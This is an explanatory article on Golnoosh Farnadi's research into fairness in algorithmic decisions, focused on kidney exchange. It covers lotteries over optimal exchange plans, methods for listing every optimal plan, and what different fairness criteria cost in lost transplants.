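# Golnoosh Farnadi's research on fairness in combinatorial optimization and algorithmic decision-making

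## Why is choosing an optimal solution a question of fairness?

Combinatorial optimization is the search for the best option in a finite but usually enormous set: the best timetable for a school, the shortest delivery route, the largest set of organ swaps that hospitals can carry out together. When the options are different ways of distributing something people need, choosing one also determines who goes without. Researchers on fairness in this field study how to choose fairly and what is lost by doing so.

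Golnoosh Farnadi is an assistant professor of computer science at McGill University and a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Since 2021 she has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a five-year research grant from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which CIFAR has renewed (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*). Her doctorate was on profiling social media users. She told Davidson (2021), in *Reducing discrimination and bias in AI*, that she switched to studying fairness when companies asked to use her software for hiring. From 2018 to 2020 she was a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, where she worked on fair sequential decisions under uncertainty.

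### From predictions to decisions

According to CIFAR's *Golnoosh Farnadi*, her research builds on two fields that took up fairness independently: machine learning and operations research. Machine learning researchers usually check whether a model's predictions are fair. But people are affected by the decisions made from those predictions, so the decisions have to be fair. Researchers in operations research, which uses mathematical optimization to plan things like transport and staffing, put fairness requirements on decisions, but their methods are often deterministic (the same input always gives the same output) and make little use of data. Farnadi wants to combine the two approaches.

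Accurate predictions can still lead to very unequal decisions. Suppose a training course has 100 places and 200 applicants, 100 from each of two towns. A model puts the chance of finishing the course at 0.60 for everyone from Northtown and 0.59 for everyone from Southtown, and both figures are exactly right. An audit comparing the model's accuracy across the towns would find nothing wrong. But if an administrator who wants as many graduates as possible admits the applicants with the highest scores, all 100 places go to Northtown because of a difference of one percentage point.

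So fair predictions do not guarantee fair decisions, at least if "fair" means equally accurate. But the case does not prove that the admissions are unfair. The administrator has a slight reason for them, since they are expected to produce 60 graduates, while admitting students from Southtown would be expected to produce 59. We cannot use accuracy figures to determine how large a difference in treatment such a slight reason can justify, because that is a question about decisions.

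Tanvir Ahmed Khan, a doctoral student in economics, makes a related point in a policy paper that the John Deutsch Institute's *On Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026) introduces. Khan thinks policymakers are wrong to ask whether the algorithm is fair, because in most high-stakes settings it only produces a score, which a loan officer or judge then interprets. Khan therefore attributes the gap to human judgment, but in the training course it arises in the step that turns scores into places, which involves no human judgment.

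There are two main ways to define a fair decision. One is group fairness, which sets a requirement on how a predefined group fares as a whole. Here it might mean 50 places for each town. The administrator must then choose 50 people from each town out of 100 with identical scores, and any deterministic method, such as alphabetical order, favours some applicants for reasons unrelated to the course.

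Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, pointed to a worse possibility: an organisation can meet a quota while deliberately choosing the wrong members of the group. They proposed individual fairness instead, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. In their definition, $d(x,y)$ measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and $M(x)$ is the probability distribution over outcomes that person $x$ faces. A rule is fair if, for every two people,

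$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y),$$

where $D$ is a distance between probability distributions. For a yes-or-no decision, with the simplest choice of $D$, two people's chances of a yes may differ by no more than the distance between them.

If the distance between two applicants is the gap in their scores, any Northtown applicant is 0.01 away from any Southtown applicant. Filling the course from the top gives them chances of 1 and 0, which badly violates the condition. A lottery that gives each Northtown applicant a 50.5% chance and each Southtown applicant 49.5% satisfies it, and yields about 59.5 expected graduates. No deterministic rule can do the same, because every chance would be either 0 or 1. Any two people less than 1 apart would have to get the same answer, and there are not enough places to admit everybody. This definition therefore supports Farnadi's complaint about deterministic methods,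 since only a lottery can satisfy it when similar people compete for too few places.

Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying a particular measure of similarity, $d$, is among the hardest parts of their framework. Farnadi likewise told the interviewer for Mila's *Making AI fairer* that what makes two job applicants similar is very different from what makes two patients similar.

Fair rules can also reduce the total benefit. Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2014), in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange*, measure the loss with a formula that they adapt from earlier work by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis. If $u$ is the total benefit, $M^*$ the outcome that maximizes it and $M^*_f$ the outcome under the fair rule, the price of fairness is

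$$\text{POF} = \frac{u(M^*) - u(M^*_f)}{u(M^*)}.$$

For the training course, the lottery reduces the total by $(60 - 59.5)/60$, or about 0.8%. The formula measures only the change in the total and doesn't show who bears the loss.

### Kidney exchange as an optimization problem

A patient with kidney failure needs dialysis or a transplant, and a transplant is generally better. Many patients have a relative or friend who is willing to give them a kidney but cannot, because their blood types are incompatible or the patient has antibodies against the donor's tissue. Kidney exchange programs let these patients swap donors. If Ann's donor is compatible with Bob and Bob's donor is compatible with Ann, both patients get a kidney.

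Programs represent their pool as a compatibility graph. Each patient-donor pair is a point, or vertex, and an arrow runs from pair $v$ to pair $u$ if the donor in $v$ could give a kidney to the patient in $u$. A swap is a cycle, a closed loop of arrows in which every donor gives and every patient receives. A non-directed donor, who offers a kidney without having a patient of their own, can start a chain, in which they give to a patient in the pool, that patient's donor gives to another patient, and so on. The last donor gives to someone on the waiting list for deceased donors' kidneys, or starts a new chain in the next round.

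Cycles have to be short because surgeons perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time, which takes four surgical teams for a two-way swap and six for a three-way swap. If the operations weren't simultaneous, a donor might withdraw once their own patient had a kidney. A contract would be of little help because, according to Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2005) in *Pairwise kidney exchange*, American law, which bans the sale of organs, is unlikely to allow a binding promise of a future kidney.

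The usual limit on cycles is three pairs. Farnadi, St-Arnaud and colleagues apply the same limit to chains in *Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs*, the 2021 paper that began Farnadi's work on the subject. European programs typically stop at three or four for both, while American ones set no limit on chains. The case for short chains is weaker than for short cycles. In *Optimizing Kidney Exchange with Transplant Chains*, which the 2021 paper cites on this point, Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm prove that chains longer than three bring no benefit in large theoretical pools, but they warn that real-world results contradict this. Farnadi and colleagues chose the limit partly for simplicity. Their method also works with longer exchanges, but more slowly.

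Choosing which swaps to carry out is then an integer program, an optimization problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and variables that must be whole numbers. Let $C$ be the set of all permitted cycles and chains, and $V$ the set of all pairs and non-directed donors. For each exchange $c$ in $C$, the variable $x_c$ is 1 if the program carries it out and 0 if not, and $w_c$ is its benefit, usually the number of transplants. The task is to

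$$\text{maximize } \sum_{c \in C} w_c x_c$$

$$\text{subject to } \sum_{c \,:\, v \in c} x_c \le 1 \ \text{ for every } v \in V, \qquad x_c \in \{0,1\} \ \text{ for every } c \in C.$$

The inequality limits each donor to one exchange, because a donor can give only one kidney. An exchange plan is any set of exchanges that satisfies the constraints, and an optimal plan is one that reaches the maximum.

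### Three plans with three transplants each

The integer program can have more than one optimal plan. Farnadi and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of five patient-donor pairs, numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and one non-directed donor, number 5. All four cycles pass through pair 3, so a plan can include only one of them. One is a two-way swap between pairs 2 and 3. Each of the other three gives kidneys to three patients, the most any plan achieves.

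| Patients who receive a kidney | Who gives to whom |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | donor 1 to patient 3, donor 3 to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | donor 2 to patient 3, donor 3 to patient 4, donor 4 to patient 2 |
| 3, 4, 6 | donor 3 to patient 4, donor 4 to patient 6, donor 6 to patient 3 |

Patient 3 gets a kidney under all three plans. Patient 1 gets one under a single plan and patient 6 under a different one, so no plan serves them both. The three plans are equally good by the program's objective, which therefore gives no reason to prefer patient 1 to patient 6. Yet the solver, the software that works out the integer program, returns one plan, and current practice is to carry it out. Which plan it returns depends heavily on the order in which staff entered the pairs and on details of the implementation, so nobody could give the patient who misses out a reason for the choice.

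A solver's arbitrary pick among optimal plans can be unfair even if nobody rigged it, because it doesn't give patients a known chance of being chosen, as a coin toss would. When Farnadi and colleagues changed their solver's random seed, the number that sets its internal random choices, it kept returning the same plans. If a program happened to list its pairs by hospital, the same hospital's patients might lose tie after tie without anyone having decided that they should.

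Ties like this also occur beyond small illustrations. In the 20-vertex test pools that Farnadi and colleagues used, an average of 12 different sets of patients (Canadian data) or 31 (US data) could receive the maximum number of transplants. Many programs narrow the choice with further criteria, such as points for priority patients or a preference for plans made up of many short cycles. Even with a series of such criteria applied, the larger test pools still had thousands of optimal plans.

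Farnadi and colleagues therefore apply individual fairness to the choice among optimal plans. Their version is simpler than Dwork and colleagues' because it needs no measure of similarity. In effect, it sets the distance between any two patients in the pool to zero and calls for their selection probabilities, meaning their chances of being in the plan that is carried out, to be as equal as possible. Full equality is usually impossible, as patient 3 shows. But a lottery over optimal plans can bring the chances closer together without reducing the number of transplants, because every plan in the draw is optimal.

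### Earlier work on fairness in kidney exchange

Before 2021 most of this research was about group fairness, and the group was nearly always hard-to-match patients. Doctors use a patient's antibodies to estimate the percentage of donors who would be incompatible, and patients at 80% or more are considered hard to match. These patients wait about three times as long as others. They made up roughly 60% of the US national exchange that Dickerson and colleagues studied, compared with about 17% of adults on the waiting list for deceased donors' kidneys. A program that maximizes only the number of transplants tends to leave them unmatched, because few arrows in the graph point to them.

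Dickerson and colleagues proposed two remedies. One adds a constraint to the integer program so that it maximizes the number of transplants only among plans that include at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the hard-to-match patients. Fast solvers avoid listing every cycle by generating promising ones as they go, and a constraint on the whole plan makes those cycles much harder to find. The other remedy, which works with existing solvers, multiplies the value of each transplant to a hard-to-match patient by $1 + \beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, two such transplants are worth as much as three ordinary ones, and with any higher value the program would choose the two over the three. In theory, favoring hard-to-match patients reduces the total number of transplants only slightly in large pools, but on real data the loss was sometimes substantial.

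In *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective With Application to Kidney Exchange*, McElfresh and Dickerson later designed a rule with a single parameter that caps the loss. Priorities can also conflict. In *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange*, Gao (2019) weighed hard-to-match patients against those who cannot wait and found an advantage to putting urgent patients first in the standard model.

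Giving priority to a group breaks some ties but not others. If patient 6 in the graph above is hard to match and the others are not, the program chooses the plan {3, 4, 6}. If patients 1 and 6 are both hard to match, or neither is, the program still uses whichever plan the solver returns.

The 2021 paper presents itself as the first on individual fairness in kidney exchange, but Roth and colleagues had worked out how to even out individual chances in 2005, for programs that allow only two-way swaps. If patient 1 can swap with patient 2 or patient 3, but patients 2 and 3 cannot swap with each other, either swap is optimal. Tossing a fair coin gives patient 1 a kidney for certain and the other two a chance of one half each, and no other lottery over the two plans treats patients 2 and 3 equally. Roth and colleagues proved that every such pool has a most even lottery, meaning that the lowest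 chance, the sum of the two lowest, the sum of the three lowest and so on are all at least as large as under any other lottery. This lottery also gives patients no incentive to hide a willing donor or turn down a compatible kidney. Fair optimization was therefore not always deterministic, even in this small field, so CIFAR is right to say "often".

Their results depend on allowing only two-way swaps. Under that restriction, every plan that cannot help one more patient without dropping another has the same number of transplants, so giving someone priority never lowers the total. With three-way swaps, priority can lower the total. In another of their examples, patient 4 can only swap with patient 1, while patients 1, 2 and 3 can form a three-way cycle, so putting patient 4 first means two transplants instead of three. Farnadi and colleagues also note that once a program allows exchanges among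 more than two pairs, the most even lottery, one that is best on every one of those sums, may not exist.

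## How can patients be given equal chances without losing a transplant?

Farnadi and colleagues list every optimal plan for a pool, then set each plan's probability of being chosen in a lottery. Because the lottery includes only optimal plans, fairness doesn't reduce the number of transplants.

### Why it is hard to list every optimal plan

Finding one optimal plan is usually fast. In *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences*, Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues (2023) found one in about 0.03 seconds on average for pools of 70 pairs from the 2021 experiments.

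Finding all the optimal plans is much harder. In *Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs through Optimal Solutions Enumeration*, a workshop paper that preceded the 2021 one, Farnadi, Babaki and Carvalho point out that even counting them is #P-complete, including in a program that allows only two-way swaps. The class #P consists of counting problems, such as how many ways there are to pair people up. A problem in #P is #P-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Nobody knows of a fast method for any #P-complete problem. Listing the plans can't be easier than counting them, since anyone with a complete list could count its entries.

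### Four ways to build the list

The most direct method reuses the integer program for choosing swaps. Once a solver has found the maximum number of transplants, $\text{OPT}$, the program no longer needs an objective. It keeps its old constraints and adds

$$\sum_{c \in C} |c|\, x_c = \text{OPT},$$

where $|c|$ is the number of transplants in exchange $c$. Each time the solver finds a plan $x^k$, a further constraint rules that plan out:

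$$\sum_{c \,:\, x^k_c = 0} x_c + \sum_{c \,:\, x^k_c = 1} (1 - x_c) \ge 1.$$

The left side counts the exchanges on which a new plan differs from plan $k$, so this constraint, called a "no-good cut", requires at least one exchange to change. In the three-plan graph, the solver would find the plans one by one and have no solution left after the third cut, which would prove that the list is complete. But every plan found adds a constraint, so a pool with 100,000 optimal plans ends up with 100,000 cuts.

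Constraint programming avoids the cuts by working through a search tree. Each branch fixes one more decision, and no two branches lead to the same plan, so the search doesn't need to remember what it has already found. The model has a variable $X[v]$ for every vertex $v$, whose value is the vertex that receives a kidney from $v$'s donor (its successor). If $v$ takes no part, $X[v] = v$. In the three-plan graph donor 3 can give to patient 2 or patient 4, so $X[3]$ can be 2, 4 or 3. The constraints are:

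- AllDifferent: no two variables have the same value. Nobody then gets two kidneys, and the successors must form closed loops.
- For every $v$, either $X[v] = v$, or $X[X[v]] = v$, or $X[X[X[v]]] = v$. Following the arrows from any vertex leads back to it within three steps, which limits cycles to three pairs.
- The number of vertices with $X[v] \ne v$ equals $\text{OPT}$.

To represent chains, the model includes a dummy vertex for each non-directed donor. Every pair has an arrow to this vertex, and the vertex has a single arrow to the donor, so a chain also closes into a loop.

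After each choice, a constraint programming solver runs procedures called propagators, which delete values that can no longer appear in a solution. Farnadi and colleagues wrote one for kidney exchange. Before the search starts, it lists all two-way and three-way cycles. For each arrow, it stores a bitset, a row of zeros and ones that marks the cycles using that arrow. Another bitset tracks which cycles are still possible.

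Suppose the search rules out a transplant from donor 3 to patient 4 in the three-plan graph. Two of the four cycles include that transplant, so the propagator removes them, leaving the three-way cycle of pairs 1, 2 and 3 and the swap between pairs 2 and 3. The propagator then solves the integer program over the remaining cycles without requiring whole numbers. This makes it a linear program, which is much easier to solve and whose maximum is never lower than the integer program's. If that maximum is below $\text{OPT}$, no plan on this branch is optimal, and the search backtracks.

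Here the maximum is still three, so the search continues. The propagator deletes every arrow that isn't part of a remaining cycle, which rules out patients 4 and 6. If the search then excludes the donation from donor 2 to patient 1, only the two-way swap remains, so the bound drops to two and the search abandons the branch. In the 50-vertex US pools that both versions could finish, the propagator reduced the average search tree from 9.7 million nodes to 1.7 million, according to the appendix by Farnadi and colleagues.

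The fourth method is greedy and does not try to find every optimal plan. Each new plan must include at least one patient who is in none of the plans found so far, and the method stops when there is no such plan. The result is a covering set, in which everyone who is in some optimal plan appears at least once. This set never has more plans than there are patients, but the best lottery over it can be worse than the best lottery over the full list. Suppose a program allows only two-way swaps and has three pairs, any two of which can swap. Two plans cover all three patients, but the best lottery over those two gives someone a chance of only 1/2. With all three plans, everybody can have a chance of 2/3.

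### Merging plans that serve the same patients

Many optimal plans differ only in who gives to whom. If four pairs are all compatible with one another, they can form two-way swaps in three ways, and all four patients get a kidney in each case.

Farnadi and colleagues prove that one plan for each set of patients is enough to find the best lottery. If two plans serve the same patients, moving the probability of one to the other leaves every patient's chance of selection unchanged. The lottery is therefore exactly as fair as before by any measure that depends only on those chances. Both the integer programming and constraint programming methods can be adapted to list only one plan per set.

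The result does not extend to a lottery that gives every plan the same weight. If 90 optimal plans serve one set of patients and 10 serve another, such a lottery gives the first set a 90% chance before plans that serve the same patients are merged, and a 50% chance afterward. Equal weights on unmerged plans therefore favor patients whose swaps can be arranged in more ways.

### Choosing the lottery

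Let $S$ now stand for an optimal plan, $\mathcal{S}$ for the list of them and $\delta_S$ for the probability that the lottery gives to plan $S$. Patient $v$'s selection probability is the total probability of the plans that include them,

$$p(v) = \sum_{S \,:\, v \in S} \delta_S.$$

One way to choose the probabilities is to make the lowest chance as high as possible, which is a linear program:

$$\text{maximize } z$$

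$$\text{subject to } z \le \sum_{S \,:\, v \in S} \delta_S \ \text{ for every patient } v, \qquad \sum_{S \in \mathcal{S}} \delta_S = 1, \qquad \delta_S \ge 0.$$

The variable $z$ can't exceed any patient's chance, so maximizing it makes the lowest chance as high as possible. "Every patient" has to mean every patient in at least one optimal plan, because anyone else has a chance of zero under all these lotteries and would keep $z$ at zero.

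The other criteria measure how far the chances are from their average, $\bar p$. L1 is the sum of the absolute deviations, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$L_1 = \sum_v |p(v) - \bar p|, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_v (p(v) - \bar p)^2}.$$

L1 also gives a linear program. Each patient gets an extra variable $d_v$ that must be at least $p(v) - \bar p$ and at least $\bar p - p(v)$, and minimizing the sum of these variables makes each one equal the patient's absolute deviation. L2 gives a convex program, which solvers also handle well.

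All the plans have the same number of transplants, so the patients' selection probabilities always add up to the same total, and any chance that one patient loses goes to another. A common objection to measures of dispersion, that one can improve them by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone, therefore doesn't apply here.

The lotteries in the three-plan graph compare as follows, with weights listed for the plans {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 6}, in that order.

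| Weights | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Patient 6 | L1 | L2 squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.07 | 0.31 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The top row is current practice if the solver happens to return {1, 2, 3} first. The bottom row has the highest possible minimum chance. No plan serves both patient 1 and patient 6, so their chances add up to at most 1 and the lower of the two can't be above 1/2. The lottery can reach 1/2 only by dropping the middle plan, although that plan is also optimal. This lowers the chances of patients 2 and 4 below the 2/3 they would have with equal weights.

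L1 does not distinguish between the last two rows, while L2 and the maximum-minimum criterion both single out the bottom one. But if one patient's chance can't rise above 5%, the maximum-minimum criterion rates all lotteries that give that patient 5% and nobody less as equally good, however unequal the other patients' chances are. This may help explain why Farnadi and colleagues found L2 the most robust of their criteria when they scored each criterion's lottery by the other criteria.

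Reordering the input may not vary a solver's choice, just as changing its random seed did not. In an example by Demeulemeester and colleagues, a school has three places and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will only attend together. The school can admit either the twins and one other applicant or the three non-twins. Two widely used commercial solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX, always chose the three non-twins under default settings, whatever order the applicants were entered in. A lottery that chose the non-twins 40% of the time, and each of the three options that include the twins 20% of the time, would give all five applicants a 60% chance.

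### What the experiments found

Farnadi and colleagues tested the methods on 600 simulated pools of 20 to 70 vertices. The pools came from two datasets, each with 50 pools at each of six sizes. One dataset follows the characteristics of US patients. The other comes from a generator based on the Canadian program and has no non-directed donors. Each method had a time limit of 30 minutes per pool.

No-good cuts could handle pools of up to 40 vertices. Constraint programming with the special propagator reached 70, but it timed out on about half of the larger pools. The greedy method finished most pools quickly.

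Pools with 70 vertices had on average 616,120 optimal plans in the Canadian data and 788,673 in the US data. Many of these plans give kidneys to the same patients, and merging them left averages of 2,750 and 10,953 different sets of patients. The true averages are probably higher, because these seem to cover only the pools that the method finished, and pools with more plans take longer.

The appendix reports the lowest selection probability of any patient in the US pools. Under the solver's first plan, it averaged 0.14 in pools with 20 vertices and 0.00 in those with 70. Under the L1 lottery, the averages were 0.42 and 0.11. An 11% chance is small, but the worst-placed patients in the larger pools had none under the first plan, even though they could have been treated without reducing the number of transplants.

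Farnadi and colleagues also compared the L2 lottery with group fairness, which they enforced by requiring a plan to include as many hard-to-match patients as any plan can. These are the averages for US pools with 70 vertices:

| | Solver's first plan | Fair lottery (L2) | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hard-to-match patients who get a kidney | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Number of transplants | 24.33 | 24.33 | 23.67 |
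| Sum of squared deviations | 15.80 | 12.11 | 15.58 |

The lottery made chances more equal without losing any transplants, and hard-to-match patients did about as well as under the first plan. The difference between 0.46 and 0.49 is small compared with the variation between pools (a standard deviation of about 0.17), and at smaller sizes the two were almost identical. Group fairness helped hard-to-match patients considerably more, but lost about 2.7% of transplants.

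The bottom row is less informative about group fairness than it looks. The original table labels it a logarithm, but the figures match the plain sum of squared deviations. Any single plan that treats $k$ out of $n$ patients has a sum of $k(1 - k/n)$, whoever those patients are, and for 24.33 out of 70 that is about 15.9. So group fairness scores badly because it was tested as a single plan, and it scores slightly better than the solver's first plan only because it treats fewer people. A program could apply the group requirement first and then hold a lottery among the plans that meet it. Demeulemeester and colleagues take this view, assuming that the decision-maker has already built any group requirements into the set of optimal solutions.

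Equal weights look risky for the patients the lottery is most meant to help. Farnadi and colleagues were struck by how well this simple rule did on several of their measures. But when Demeulemeester and colleagues reran the US pools, equal weights left the lowest chance among patients below 5% of the best achievable value in 30 of the 50 pools with 70 pairs. These figures are approximate because they stopped after 1,000 plans per pool, and the first 1,000 may not be typical of the rest.

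### Patients in no optimal plan

Some patients are in no optimal plan, so a lottery over optimal plans cannot help them. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2022), in *Adaptation, Comparison and Practical Implementation of Fairness Schemes in Kidney Exchange Programs*, acknowledge this as the drawback of a zero price of fairness, meaning that no transplants are lost to make the selection fairer.

The 2021 paper took a first step towards including them by also allowing plans that fall slightly short of the maximum. The number of plans then grows very quickly, from 164 to 213,250 in one pool of 40 vertices, so Farnadi and colleagues used the greedy method. At 70 vertices, giving up one transplant, or about 4% of the total, brought 98–99% of patients into some plan, and the same share of hard-to-match patients. Giving up three covered everyone. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) later proved, in *Optimizing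 for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, that giving up three is always enough to cover the patients who can be in a two-way or three-way swap. No plan can include patients who can't be in any swap, so the percentages presumably leave them out.

Farnadi and colleagues conclude that a program can have both individual and group fairness with minimal loss. Their evidence is weaker than the coverage percentages suggest, because being in some plan only means that a patient's chance can be above zero. The percentages don't show how large that chance is, and it could be very small.

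The 2021 method is also suitable only for small pools, according to St-Arnaud and colleagues, and its timeouts at 70 vertices support this. The difficulty lies in building the complete list of plans, not in the lottery itself. Later methods generate only the plans they need, and Chang and colleagues used this approach to compute a fair lottery for 200 pairs in about ten seconds.

The experiments also cover only a single round of matching, whereas real pools change as patients join, leave and become sicker. A patient with an 11% chance in every round is much worse off than one who has that chance once and is then almost certain of a kidney. Farnadi and colleagues leave open whether their lotteries would stop patients with the worst chances from accumulating in the pool over time.

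## What does fairness cost when plans with fewer transplants are allowed?

Some patients can get a kidney only under a plan with fewer transplants than the maximum. To include them, St-Arnaud and colleagues (preprint 2022; *European Journal of Operational Research*, 2025) allow lotteries over all feasible plans of any size. The price of fairness, which is the share of the maximum number of transplants lost under a rule, can then be above zero.

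Their example has six patient-donor pairs, numbered 1 to 6, and one non-directed donor. Pairs 1, 2 and 3 can form a three-way cycle, or pair 1 can swap with pair 4. The non-directed donor can start a chain that gives kidneys to patients 5 and 6. The three-way cycle and the chain together treat five patients, which is the maximum. Patient 4 can get a kidney only through the swap with pair 1, and the best plan with that swap treats four patients.

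An even lottery between the two plans gives patient 4 a 1/2 chance of a transplant instead of none. The expected number of transplants falls from 5 to 4.5, so the price of fairness is 0.1. A lottery over optimal plans only shifts chances between patients, but here patients 2 and 3 each lose a chance of 1/2 while patient 4 gains only 1/2.

### Four criteria

St-Arnaud and colleagues compare four ways to choose the lottery. As before, $p(v)$ is patient $v$'s selection probability, and patients who are in no feasible plan are excluded.

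- Individual fairness minimizes L1, the total deviation from the average chance.
- The Rawlsian criterion, after the philosopher John Rawls, maximizes the lowest selection probability.
- The Aristotelian criterion, based on Aristotle's view that prior claims should count, maximizes the expected number of hard-to-match patients who get a kidney. It is a form of group fairness.
- The Nash criterion, after the mathematician John Nash, maximizes $\sum_v \log p(v)$.

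The Nash criterion works by comparing percentage changes. A lottery $p$ satisfies it if, for every other possible lottery $p'$,

$$\sum_v \frac{p'(v) - p(v)}{p(v)} \le 0.$$

The even lottery fails this test. Raising the five-patient plan's probability from 1/2 to 2/3 would increase the chances of patients 2 and 3 by a third each and reduce patient 4's by a third, so the proportional changes add up to a positive total. At 2/3, the proportional gains and losses from any further shift cancel out. Chang and colleagues get the same probabilities for a small pool in which a two-way and a three-way cycle share a patient.

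The next table applies each criterion to the example. Where several lotteries tie, it shows the one with the most transplants.

| Criterion | Patients 2 and 3 | Patient 4 | Expected transplants | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of transplants only | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Nash | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4.67 | 0.07 |
| Rawlsian | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4.5 | 0.10 |
| Aristotelian, if only patient 4 is hard to match | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
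| Individual fairness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row is correct. Patient 1 is in both cycles, so patient 1's chance is always the sum of patient 2's and patient 4's. The three chances can be equal only if they are all zero, and carrying out no transplants gives a perfect L1 score. This could not happen in the 2021 paper, because every plan in the lottery had the maximum number of transplants.

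The Rawlsian and Aristotelian criteria allow a milder kind of waste. If the program ran the chain only half the time, the lowest chance would still be 1/2, so the Rawlsian score would not change. But the expected number of transplants would drop from 4.5 to 3.5.

### Counting transplants as well

One remedy is to include the number of transplants in the objective. Let $T$ be the expected number of transplants and $F$ the fairness score, with best possible values $T^*$ and $F^*$. Let $T_0$ be the most transplants that a lottery with the best fairness score can achieve, and $F_0$ the best fairness score that a lottery with the maximum number of transplants can achieve. St-Arnaud and colleagues try a weighted sum and a product of gains:

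$$\frac{T}{T^* - T_0} + \frac{F}{F^* - F_0} \qquad \text{and} \qquad (T - T_0)(F - F_0).$$

Under the Nash criterion, $F_0$ would often be minus infinity, because a maximum plan may give some patient zero chance of a transplant. They replace $F_0$ with the score of a pool where only one of $n$ patients can get a kidney and each has a $1/n$ chance.

In the example with the Rawlsian score, let $q$ be the probability of the five-patient plan. When $q$ is at least 1/2, $T = 4 + q$ and $F = 1 - q$. The reference values are $T_0 = 4.5$ and $F_0 = 0$. The weighted sum is then 10 for every $q$ from 1/2 to 1, so the even lottery scores the same as giving patient 4 no chance. The product is $(q - 0.5)(1 - q)$, which is highest at $q = 3/4$. Patient 4 then has a chance of 1/4, and the price of fairness is 0.05.

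Other weights would break the tie, but there is no agreed way to choose them. Using the product avoids part of this problem because changing the units of either score doesn't affect which lottery ranks first.

### Finding the lottery without listing the plans

There are far more feasible plans than optimal ones, so listing them all is hopeless. St-Arnaud and colleagues use column generation, which adds plans only as the lottery needs them. With the Rawlsian criterion, it works as follows:

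1. Start with a few plans and find the best lottery over them, which is a linear program.
2. Read off the dual values that the solver returns with its answer. A patient's dual value is the rate at which the lowest chance would rise if that patient received some extra chance from outside the lottery. It is zero for anyone whose chance is already above the lowest.
3. Search for the plan whose patients have the highest total dual value. This is the ordinary kidney exchange problem with the dual values as weights, so existing solvers can handle it.
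4. If that total is higher than the total for the plans already in use, add the new plan and go back to the first step. If not, no plan can improve the lottery.

Suppose the procedure starts with only the five-patient plan from the example. Patient 4 has the lowest chance, zero, so patient 4's dual value is 1 and everyone else's is 0. The search finds the four-patient plan, whose patients' dual values total 1, and the best lottery now chooses each plan with probability 1/2. Patient 4's dual value becomes 1/2, and those of patients 2 and 3 add up to 1/2, so both plans total 1/2. No plan treats patient 4 together with patient 2 or 3, so none has a higher total and the procedure stops after two plans.

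The other criteria and the product require more complicated programs than a linear one, but the search for a new plan works the same way. In practice, the procedure also stops once the improvements become tiny, so the lottery is a very close approximation.

In the worst case, column generation could need exponentially many searches. In 2026 Chang and colleagues proved that a procedure based on the ellipsoid method can find a lottery with at least $1 - \epsilon$ times the best possible fairness score, using a number of searches polynomial in the size of the pool and $1/\epsilon$. The result applies to concave measures that never fall when someone's chance rises. L1 does not qualify, since raising one patient's chance can make the chances less equal.

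This doesn't make the whole computation polynomial, because each search must find a best plan. That problem is NP-hard once a program allows three-way cycles, and researchers know of no polynomial method for any NP-hard problem. Chang and colleagues have exact polynomial methods for programs limited to two-way swaps, even when some transplants count more than others, and extend them to chains of up to two transplants. With chains of three, even finding a maximum plan is NP-hard.

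### What the lotteries cost

St-Arnaud and colleagues tested the criteria on 190 simulated pools of 16 to 256 pairs, with between zero and 15% as many non-directed donors as pairs. Cycles and chains could include at most three patients, and each run had a one-hour limit. Nearly all the runs finished, but none did for the ten pools with 256 pairs and the most non-directed donors.

The averages below include only pools that every method solved. The worst plan is the smallest one the lottery might draw, measured as a share of the maximum number of patients.

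| Criterion | Price: alone | Price: weighted sum | Price: product | Worst plan: alone | Worst plan: weighted sum | Worst plan: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.118 | 0.489 | 0.551 | 0.541 |
| Rawlsian | 0.089 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.566 | 0.697 | 0.806 |
| Aristotelian | 0.074 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.905 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Nash | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.967 |

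Under individual fairness, the lotteries must mostly have given up either nearly all the transplants or hardly any, so the average of 0.408 is not typical of any pool. The standard deviation is 0.461, close to the highest possible value of 0.491 for a quantity between 0 and 1 with that average.

Combining individual fairness with the number of transplants only partly solves the problem. In one pool of 32 pairs, the maximum was 16 transplants, with an L1 of 5.7. Individual fairness alone gave no transplants. The weighted sum gave 12 on average, with an L1 of 2.9. The product gave 10.5, about a third fewer than the maximum, with an L1 of 2.3. St-Arnaud and colleagues suggest allowing only maximal plans, to which no further exchange can be added, but they didn't test this. It would exclude the empty plan, but not a small plan that blocks larger ones.

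Rawlsian lotteries appear to lose far fewer transplants when the rules also count the number of transplants. Part of the difference probably comes from eliminating waste, like the chain that runs only half the time. But the combined rules can also lower the worst-off patient's chance, as they did for patient 4, and the figures don't show how much of the difference came from that.

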